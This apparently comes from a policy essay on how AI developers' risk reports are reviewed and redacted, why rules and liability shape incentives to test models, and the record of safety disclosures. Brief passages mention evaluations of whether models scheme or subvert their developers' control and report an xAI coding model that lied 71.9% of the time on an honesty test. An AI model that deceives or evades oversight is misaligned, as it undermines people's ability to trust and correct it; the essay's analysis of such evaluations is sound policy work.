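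Anthropic does not promise any particular response if a reviewer finds the information inadequate. It intends reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its staff, and describes the practice as an experiment. A bad review could embarrass the company, but its executives normally have the final say.

Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted when readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The second condition doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell whether the model has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has also invited reviews that it wasn't obliged to get, including METR's reviews of the August report.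 A small change in the wording would require a review whenever a company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Answers that the developer withholds

Anthropic's policy lets the company redact its risk reports for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property or people's privacy, to keep dangerous information from the public, and possibly for other reasons. The company promises to disclose each redaction and to try to justify it briefly. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

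How worried readers should be about a redaction depends on why the developer made it. Suppose that 10 of 100 findings are alarming. If the developer redacts findings for reasons unrelated to danger, each redacted finding has a 10% chance of being alarming. If it redacts nine of the 10 alarming findings and nine of the 90 reassuring ones, that chance is 50%. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, but a reviewer who has seen the full version can.

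METR tries to tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of it had changed METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For its February assessment of automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark where this non-public evidence influenced its conclusions.

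A statement about redactions doesn't help if the developer can stop the whole review from appearing. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. But as long as a company has a veto, readers can't be sure that the reviews they see are typical.

By November, the terms had changed. For its review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's August report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. The same terms covered METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in that assessment, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and published a table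 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their own work. This is a serious argument, especially in an assessment of whether AI research is moving dangerously fast. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes access for evaluators as a substitute for publication. The company can't publish everything, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

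However, the arrangement requires the public to trust the evaluator. According to Brinsa, the main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and this was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Outsiders have more reason to want to examine the evidence themselves when experts who have seen it disagree.

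On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee for business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

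If a committee can keep the evidence confidential, the fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold it from the committee than from the public. Anthropic may doubt that the committee could keep it confidential. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, might be an easier choice for a second reader. A second evaluator would also help, because two groups that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one.

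### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, though he welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

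Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. It will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

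A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that there was a gap, but not that it concerned the monitoring.

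Transluce, which isn't taking payment from OpenAI, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can tell a refused request from a test that nobody thought of.

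The tightest restriction covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one but can't publish any results about it. A developer's internal models can be more capable than the ones it sells, and they have the most opportunity to sabotage its research. Because the ban covers reassuring results too, readers can't treat silence as a sign of trouble. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act on them.

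## Which rules make it pay to investigate?

An outside reviewer can point out that a test is missing, but usually only the developer can decide to run it. Whether running it makes financial sense depends on what happens if nobody does. Take a hypothetical developer that cares only about money and thinks there is a 30% chance (p) that its model is dangerous. A test for the danger would cost $5 million (k), and safeguards would cost $40 million (C). Assume that the test is always right, the safeguards always work and nobody can sue.

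If an unknown counts as risk, a developer that skips the test has to pay $40 million for safeguards. If it runs the test, it pays $5 million and has a 30% chance of needing the safeguards as well, so its expected cost is 5 + 0.3 × 40, or $17 million. Testing therefore saves $23 million on average. In general, if safeguards cost C, the test costs k, and the chance of needing safeguards after the test is p, the expected saving is C − (k + pC), or (1 − p)C − k.

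If a framework treats "we don't know" the same as a finding of no danger, a developer can skip the test at no cost. If it runs the test, it pays k for the test and, with probability p, finds danger and must spend C on safeguards. The average gain from testing is therefore −pC − k, or −$17 million.

If the developer never has to add safeguards, whatever it answers, paying to investigate gets it only information. Its gain from investigating is −k, or −$5 million.

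| How the rule treats an unknown | Cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as risk | $40m | $17m | +$23m |
| Counts as clear | $0 | $17m | −$17m |
| Changes nothing | $0 | $5m | −$5m |

The first two gains differ by $40 million, the cost of the safeguards. A developer whose rule counts an unknown as clear also has less reason to test than one with no rule about the danger. For example, a $6 million contract from a customer who wanted to see test results would make testing pay for the developer with no rule, but not for the one that counts an unknown as clear. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that environmental laws create a similar problem by failing to make companies assess the harm they might do, and then burdening those that do assess it with additional regulation.

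### When a test may not settle the question

Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive. If an unknown counts as risk and a share q of tests are inconclusive, the developer avoids the safeguards only when the test is conclusive and clean. Its expected gain from testing is (1 − q)(1 − p)C − k, or 28(1 − q) − 5 in millions of dollars. If half of all tests are inconclusive, the gain falls from $23 million to $9 million. If q is above about 0.82, the gain is negative and the developer does better to add the safeguards without testing.

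When an unknown counts as clear, an inconclusive result saves the developer money. Testing costs k + (1 − q)pC, which is $17 million for a perfect test but $11 million for one that is inconclusive half the time. If this developer were forced to test, it would therefore prefer a test that is usually inconclusive.

Whether testing pays also depends on how likely the developer thinks the model is to be dangerous. If the developer puts the chance at 90%, even a perfect test has an expected loss of $1 million under a rule that counts an unknown as risk (0.1 × $40 million − $5 million). Above the break-even point of 87.5%, the developer adds safeguards without testing, which protects the public, but no one learns whether the model is dangerous.

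Existing safeguards have the same effect. If a developer has already built its filters and would save only $4 million by switching them off, it loses $2.2 million by testing. If it has promised to keep them whatever happens, as Anthropic has for known types of chemical and biological weapons, no answer changes what it does, and it loses $5 million by testing.

Some questions are too expensive for anyone to answer. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) separates "preventable" uncertainty, which exists because nobody has paid for reasonable research, from uncertainty that science cannot resolve. She cites a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals and three million controls to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals (the rule of three again). If safeguards cost $40 million and the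 chance of danger is 30%, a test that costs more than $28 million doesn't pay under any of the three rules. Counting an unknown as risk would then lead to permanent safeguards instead of research, even though the danger might not exist.

### Making developers pay for harm

Suppose an unknown still counts as clear, but a developer loses L on average if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Skipping the test now costs pL. Testing still costs k + pC, because the safeguards prevent the harm. Testing pays if pL is greater than k + pC, so L must exceed C + k/p, or about $57 million.

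Liability affects different developers from those that respond most to a rule that counts unknowns as risk. Under that rule, a confident developer, which sees only a 10% chance of danger, would gain $31 million from testing because it expects to avoid the safeguards. Liability alone would make it test only if L exceeded $90 million. For a worried developer, which sees an 80% chance of danger, an L of about $46 million would be enough.

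L is an average, so it can be small even when the possible harm is enormous. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it won't test.

The calculation changes more drastically if L falls only on developers that knew about the danger. A developer that doesn't test then owes nothing. One that tests has a 30% chance of finding danger, and must then either pay for safeguards or risk L. If L is at least $40 million, the gain from testing is −$17 million, and raising L to $1 billion makes no difference. The gain was −$5 million in the earlier case where no answer changed anything, so a law meant to penalize recklessness would have made testing less attractive.

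Wagner thinks American courts created roughly this situation for toxic products, through what she calls "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". A person who falls ill decades after exposure must produce scientific evidence that the product caused the illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but can generally avoid liability by doing none. In *Deciphering the chemical soup*, Lin also calls the failure to test chemicals a rational response to the market, liability rules and regulation, and proposes public nuisance lawsuits to compel testing.

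The law doesn't always excuse ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on responsibility for AI systems, points to product cases in which courts treated sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) distinguishes this constructive knowledge from wilful blindness, where a company thinks something is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. In one of its examples, a senior manager tells compliance staff not to run any new checks for sanctioned transactions until the next audit. If the company is later found to have processed some, its decision not to check is arguably evidence against it.

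If courts always applied a "should have known" standard, developers that hadn't tested would bear L, and the threshold would return to $57 million. If a developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court will rule that it should have tested, L must exceed about $113 million for testing to pay.

Victims also have to trace the harm to the developer. Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, argues that manufacturers are discouraged from researching a product's dangers when no one else is likely to link an injury to the product, and when the legal standard comes close to requiring actual knowledge of the danger. If victims of an untested AI model could prove the link only one time in five, L would have to exceed about $283 million for investigating to be worth the cost, even under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was.

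*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes reversing this burden for developers that keep their models closed. They would have to show that their model did not cause a reported harm, while developers that registered their training methods with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. In the example, a successful reversal would lower the threshold from $283 million back towards $57 million. Developers would also want to keep good records, since these could clear them. But they might have to pay for harm caused by somebody else's model if they couldn't prove that theirs wasn't responsible.

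A negligence rule can also fail to make testing pay if firms can avoid liability without it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that courts expect a particular level of care in manufacturing. Firms in their model provide exactly that much and are never liable, so they have the same reasons to investigate as they would without liability. For AI, the rule's effect on testing therefore depends largely on whether courts treat testing as part of reasonable care.

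### What silence tells a reader

Even without a rule, customers and regulators can draw their own conclusions from a missing answer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should infer that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it might as well disclose the number.

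*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies similar reasoning to a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing a regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect when the firm is withholding information, the regulator's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best response to that is full disclosure. A regulator this skeptical treats silence as a sign of danger even if no law requires it.

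The argument fails if the seller might really not know. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't help a competitor. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, explain that in Dye's model people with bad news stay silent and so look the same as people with no news. Their example is a PhD student who has sent a paper to a journal before applying for jobs. The student would mention good news, but if the student says nothing, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, hasn't replied or never received it.

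The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there are 100 developers, and 30% of those that test have dangerous models, as do 30% of those that don't test. Suppose also that every developer with a clean result publishes it. The table shows what a reader should infer about a developer that publishes nothing.

| Developers that tested | Publish a clean result | Stay silent | Chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous |
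|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 93 | 32% |
| 50 | 35 | 65 | 46% |
| 90 | 63 | 37 | 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 100% |

If half the developers test, the 15 that find danger can avoid disclosing it and be judged to have a 46% chance of it. Polinsky and Shavell say they "ride on the coattails" of the ignorant. The 50 that didn't test are also judged to have a 46% chance of danger instead of 30%, so they would like to prove that they don't know. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify a developer's ignorance, because it couldn't be sure that the developer wasn't hiding a result. A government could do better, since it can compel people to testify under oath.

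A frontier AI developer's claim of ignorance is quite credible because so many tests are inconclusive. Silence would hurt a developer more if good tests became cheap and widespread, but only if readers were as suspicious as the theory assumes. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which people disclosed good news and withheld bad news, to a degree that depended on how they expected others to react.

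A rule that counts unknowns as risk works even if readers aren't suspicious. A developer that finds danger and hides it must add the same safeguards as one that admits it, so hiding the danger doesn't save it the $40 million. If the rule counts unknowns as clear, a developer can avoid the safeguards by hiding a bad result.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

If developers have to publish whatever they find, they can avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it.

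Suppose no rule requires safeguards, but a developer earns $100 million from a model that customers are sure is safe, and $1 million less for each percentage point of risk they perceive. Half the developers can test, and disclosure is voluntary. A silent developer earns about $54 million, because customers think there is a 46% chance that its model is dangerous. A developer that tests has a 70% chance of earning $100 million and otherwise stays silent and earns $54 million, for an average of about $86 million. Testing therefore raises its average earnings by about $32 million, well above the $5 million cost.

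Now suppose that developers must disclose every result, and that the government can enforce this. Customers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they think there is a 30% chance of danger and it earns $70 million. A developer that tests has a 70% chance of earning $100 million and a 30% chance of earning nothing, which also averages $70 million. The test is worth nothing, so no developer pays for it. It would have no reason to take even a free one. (Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, was an early study of these decisions, and the published version examined the case in which information is free.)

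Polinsky and Shavell get a less extreme result, because firms in their model can change their prices after a test. Information is therefore still worth something to firms that must disclose it, but always less than if they could keep quiet. If demand is linear, information under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society, so firms test too little. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better overall, because mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what firms know but gives firms less reason to find out more.

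This case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for catastrophic risks. The benefit of disclosure comes from good news, which leads people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. With biological weapons, the bad news matters most, and firms don't publish it when disclosure is voluntary. The model also assumes that the harm falls on customers, who buy less when they learn of a danger, but most victims of a pandemic would not be the developer's customers.

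More testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. In the example with customers, a clean result raises a developer's income without making its model safer, and much of the money it spends on testing may therefore be wasted from society's point of view. A test has more social value if it helps a developer decide when to add safeguards. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure does not give the ideal outcome if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. That seems likely for AI developers, whose staff use a model for weeks or months before release.

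Strict liability avoids much of this conflict. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers know they will be compensated for any harm, so their purchases don't depend on what the firm discloses. The firm still wants to know the risk because it has to pay for the harm. That incentive depends on the firm being able to pay, as the $1 trillion example shows.

### Testing the remedies

In every case in the table, the gain from a perfect test is −$17 million before the remedy. In the first three cases, an unknown initially counts as clear. In the fourth, no rule covers the danger at first, but the developer is liable for harm it knew about. For comparison, counting an unknown as risk from the start would raise the gain to +$23 million.

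| Remedy | Gain from testing |
|---|---|
| Duty to test, with an expected fine of $20 million | +$3m |
| A deadline halfway through the model's commercial life | +$9m |
| A free outside test that the developer can refuse | −$12m |
| Immunity for whatever the test reveals | −$5m |

A duty to test works only if the expected fine is more than $17 million. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine itself must exceed $68 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small for this developer.

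Even a large fine doesn't guarantee a good test. If a developer can satisfy the law with a $1 million test that never gives a conclusive answer, it will choose that test over one that costs $17 million on average. Regulators therefore have to say what counts as a test, which they may not know. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the cables last. The EU's Code of Practice instead calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, which is more flexible but easier to dispute.

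Polinsky and Shavell say that if regulators could enforce good testing perfectly, mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable, because firms could no longer avoid it by staying ignorant. Duties to test and to disclose therefore work better together. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without a duty to document dangers, companies have an incentive to suppress records such as an engineer's email to a supervisor about a dangerous design. If companies must keep records that outsiders can examine, the public and the courts can compare how well they manage risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits the rules for nuclear energy with preventing "strategic overlooking" of this kind.

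A deadline gives a developer time to investigate before an unknown starts to count as risk. Suppose the cost of safeguards is spread evenly over a model's commercial life, and the deadline arrives when a share d of that life has passed. The gain from testing at the deadline is (1 − d)(1 − p)C − k. If the deadline falls halfway through the model's commercial life, the gain is 0.5 × 28 − 5, or $9 million. The developer has no reason to test earlier, since it might then have to add safeguards sooner. Until the deadline, the public has no protection if the model is dangerous.

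A deadline doesn't make testing worthwhile if it comes after about 82% of the model's life has passed, because adding safeguards for the remaining time is then cheaper than testing. With a six-month deadline and a model that lasts seven months, the gain from testing is −$1 million. Because frontier models often have short lives, the deadline could apply to the question instead of the model, so that replacing a model with a similar one doesn't reset it. Otherwise a developer could avoid the deadline by releasing a new model every six months.

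Outside testers can remove the cost of the test, but the developer worries more about the cost of safeguards. If the rules count an unknown as clear, a free test still has a 30% chance of leading to $40 million of safeguards, so the developer expects to lose $12 million and will refuse the test if it can. If the rules count an unknown as risk, the developer would welcome the tester. Even a developer that saw a 90% chance of danger would expect to gain $4 million from a free test.

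It therefore matters whether the tester needs permission. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, which takes the decision away from the developer. The evaluators at OpenAI need the company's cooperation, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then see that the developer is withholding something, which comes closer to meeting Milgrom's condition for full disclosure.

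Private testers have commercial interests too. DeMarzo and colleagues find that when a monopoly certifier charges for tests, fewer sellers take them than when sellers choose the test themselves, although the certifier sets a higher standard. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) also finds that a profit-seeking certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, so sellers with bad results can again pass as uninformed. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would prefer a less precise test that more sellers took. For frontier AI, that might mean a quick check of every model instead of a year-long trial of one, though a quick check is of little use if models already score near its maximum.

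Companies that test may also want protection from lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists legal liability among the obstacles to sharing safety information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes how companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance. It recommends disclosure mandates and a government database to which companies could report incidents voluntarily and anonymously.

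Protection removes a penalty for testing, but it doesn't give developers a reason to test. If a developer is liable only for dangers it knows about, testing leaves it $17 million worse off. Complete immunity for whatever it finds reduces that loss to $5 million, the cost of the test, but also lets the developer find a danger and do nothing about it. Similarly, anonymous reporting can help spread results that companies already have, but it doesn't pay for new ones.

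Dana proposed a more careful bargain for nanotechnology, whose health risks were largely unknown. Manufacturers that tested their products before and after release would get limited relief from lawsuits but remain liable for how they responded to dangers they actually knew about. The government would oversee the tests, and the public could see the key information. All manufacturers would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that tested.

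The exception for known dangers protects the public, but because of it, a developer that finds danger must still pay for safeguards. In the example, the gain from testing returns to −$17 million, so the insurance subsidy would have to be worth more than $17 million to make testing pay. Relief from lawsuits can also encourage testing if developers are already liable for harm they didn't know about. Suppose that liability is strict and safeguards fail 10% of the time. Testing then pays only if L exceeds about $63 million, because a developer that tests and adds safeguards may still have to pay for some harm. If the law excused the developer from this remaining liability, the threshold would fall to $57 million. This modest improvement would come at the victims' expense unless insurance compensated them.

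### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that the test is always right. Suppose an unknown counts as risk and the developer can choose a test that detects only 60% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. All the harmless models and 40% of the dangerous ones would pass, or 82% of models in total. The developer would gain 0.82 × 40 − 5, or $27.8 million, compared with $23 million from a perfect test. A rule that makes testing profitable can therefore let a developer gain more by choosing a worse test.

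The temptation to use the weaker test grows with the cost of safeguards. The weaker test is worth an extra $4.8 million to the developer when safeguards cost $40 million, and an extra $48 million when they cost $400 million. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy.

A developer could also repeat the weaker test after a dangerous model fails it. Each repeat costs $5 million and has a 40% chance of saving $40 million. If the runs are independent, the model has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three. A rule that counts unknowns as risk should therefore require developers to report every test they run, including those the model fails.

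DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers tend to choose tests that are too easy, even when buyers understand the sellers' incentives. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that half of all tests give no result. In their model, sellers would choose a pass mark of about 41, which is also the average quality buyers expect from a seller who discloses nothing. A product of quality 42 would then get the same certificate as one of quality 99. A higher minimum standard would make the certificate more informative, but fewer sellers would pay for a test if testing costs differ between them.

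Strict liability can also help here. The weaker test saves the developer $40 million each time it wrongly clears a dangerous model, but the developer then pays L for the harm that model causes. If L is more than $40 million, the developer prefers the better test. Liability only for known dangers wouldn't have this effect, because the developer could show that its test had found no danger.

The model also treats information as useful only for deciding about safeguards. In practice, a test for dangerous hacking skills may also help a company improve its coding product, which reduces the net cost of the test. Other developers may learn from the test too, and each would then prefer that somebody else paid for it. As a result, there could be too little testing even under a rule that makes testing profitable for the industry as a whole. A slow test can also delay a release while competitors go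 ahead, and the delay could easily cost more than the test.

Reputation can encourage or discourage testing. If customers and recruits valued careful testing at more than $17 million, this developer would test even where an unknown counted as clear. But if the press gave more attention to a company that reported a danger than to one that never looked, honesty would put the developer at a further disadvantage.

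Finally, developers employ people who don't want to cause a catastrophe. If a developer's executives cared as much about releasing a dangerous model as about losing $60 million, it would test even without the threat of a lawsuit, because $60 million is above the $57 million threshold. A developer with less scrupulous executives might not test, and under a rule that counts unknowns as clear, skipping the test would save it an average of $17 million per model.

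## Is there evidence that organisations avoid finding out?

In experiments, many people avoid free information that would make a selfish choice harder to justify. Companies also sold thousands of chemicals with little or no public safety data while American law allowed it. The evidence on AI developers is more mixed. Many publish no safety results, but the leading ones test for some dangers that their rules don't require them to act on.

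### Choosing not to look

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber had people choose how much money they and a stranger would get. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the amounts, 74% took B.

Other choosers saw only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped, so that A would pay the stranger $5 and B only $1. The choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the payments were the original ones, only 37% of choosers took B: 75% of those who had clicked and none of those who hadn't.

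Someone who takes A without looking always earns $6, compared with an average of $5.50 for someone who looks and then always picks the option that pays the stranger $5. When the person takes A without looking, the stranger gets $3 on average instead of $5.

Some people may have stayed ignorant because they couldn't be bothered to click, so Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, made looking take no extra effort. Each chooser had to open one of two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Fair choices still fell, from 78% with full information to 22% with the choice of folders, and 53% of choosers stayed ignorant. But only 27 people made choices in this experiment, and most of those who looked and found a conflict chose selfishly anyway.

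Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they were given it, less than half the 37-point fall in the original experiment. The researchers also found signs that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

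### From students to companies

These results apply only loosely to companies. A developer that stays ignorant might save millions of dollars on safeguards or avoid legal liability, whereas the student gained only a dollar and a clear conscience. The student's information was also free and always correct, but a developer may pay for a long trial and learn little.

Companies also divide up the work. A developer employs people whose job is to look for danger, and they may want to find it. But an executive can choose not to fund a test or not to ask for its result, and no single employee has to feel responsible for the missing information. It is hard to say in advance whether a company would avoid more or less information than a student would.

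The experiments also didn't test what happens when ignorance is penalised. Participants lost no money by staying ignorant, much as a developer loses nothing when an unknown counts as clear. To test the opposite rule, the researchers could have let people take the $6 only if they had looked and found that it wouldn't hurt the stranger. The results show that some people exploit ignorance when there is no penalty, but not how many would stop if there were one.

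### Chemicals under two rules

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, but it didn't have to test the chemical. If the EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data.

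The EPA could order tests, but it generally had to show first that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people might be exposed to it, which was difficult without data. By the time of the 2005 report, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews.

In 1998 the EPA looked at almost 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found no public results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%. The missing results may include tests that companies ran but didn't publish, as well as tests that nobody ran.

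The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, has the opposite rule, "no data, no market". A company must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts of at least one tonne a year, and larger amounts require more data. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, but about three-quarters of the registrations that the European Chemicals Agency checked in detail in 2018 lacked important safety information.

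The agency tends to check registrations that it suspects of having gaps, so the share for all registrations was probably lower. There are also legitimate reasons for some gaps. REACH treats animal testing as a last resort, and a company may argue that its substance will behave like a similar one that has already been tested. But a company can also use this argument to complete the form without paying for tests, and companies could usually keep selling the substance while the agency asked for more information.

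The American and European figures aren't directly comparable. The American 43% is the share of chemicals with no basic test results at all, whereas a European registration could be deficient because of one important gap. The closest American equivalent is the 93% of high-volume chemicals without a full set of basic tests, but that set was smaller than the one REACH requires for high-volume substances. Still, "no data, no market" probably led companies to collect information they otherwise wouldn't have.

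Congress changed the American rule in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company can sell it, and must restrict the chemical if it has too little information to judge. It can also order tests more easily. The law therefore now treats missing information about a new chemical as a risk, whereas it previously treated the chemical as clear. Companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of tests with their notice.

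### Missing and late safety reports

AI developers have often released models without publishing safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

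The companies may have run tests privately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to early June, reports that Chinese law requires security assessments before some releases, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks such as AI-assisted weapons. A Chinese developer could therefore have run every test its government required without checking for these risks.

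Rules are only part of the explanation. The French company Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the institute found no published tests of Mistral Large 3 for biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research or scheming (pursuing hidden aims). Enforcement had not yet begun, and the Code requires developers to report to the AI Office, not to the public.

American companies have been late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, more than a month after releasing the model. A developer can run tests on time and report them late, so these cases are better evidence of weak disclosure than of ignorance.

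In at least one case, the developer knew the test result and released the model anyway. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A stronger duty to test would not have prevented the release, because xAI had already run the test.

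*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence about other kinds of harm. It scores 186 release reports from developers on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had reported these costs before, so a lack of methods can't easily explain the decline.

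The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies report nothing about environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". These comments fit the theory that companies respond to incentives, but they come from a small and unrepresentative group. The scores also measure only what developers reported, and a company that says nothing about its energy use may still know the figure.

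The decline wasn't uniform either. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, although only 11 models came out in the third quarter.

### Do developers test where the answer matters?

If developers test because of rules, they should test more where the result could trigger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute lists the tests that developers reported for their main models in early 2026. The table shows the four developers with the highest overall grades and whether each had a formal threshold for the danger.

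| Danger | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold |
| Hacking | Tested, no threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold | Tested, threshold |
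| Scheming and loss of control | Tested, threshold | Tested, no threshold | Tested, exploratory threshold | Tested, threshold |
| Manipulation | Tested, no threshold | No test reported, no threshold | Tested, exploratory threshold | No test reported, no threshold |

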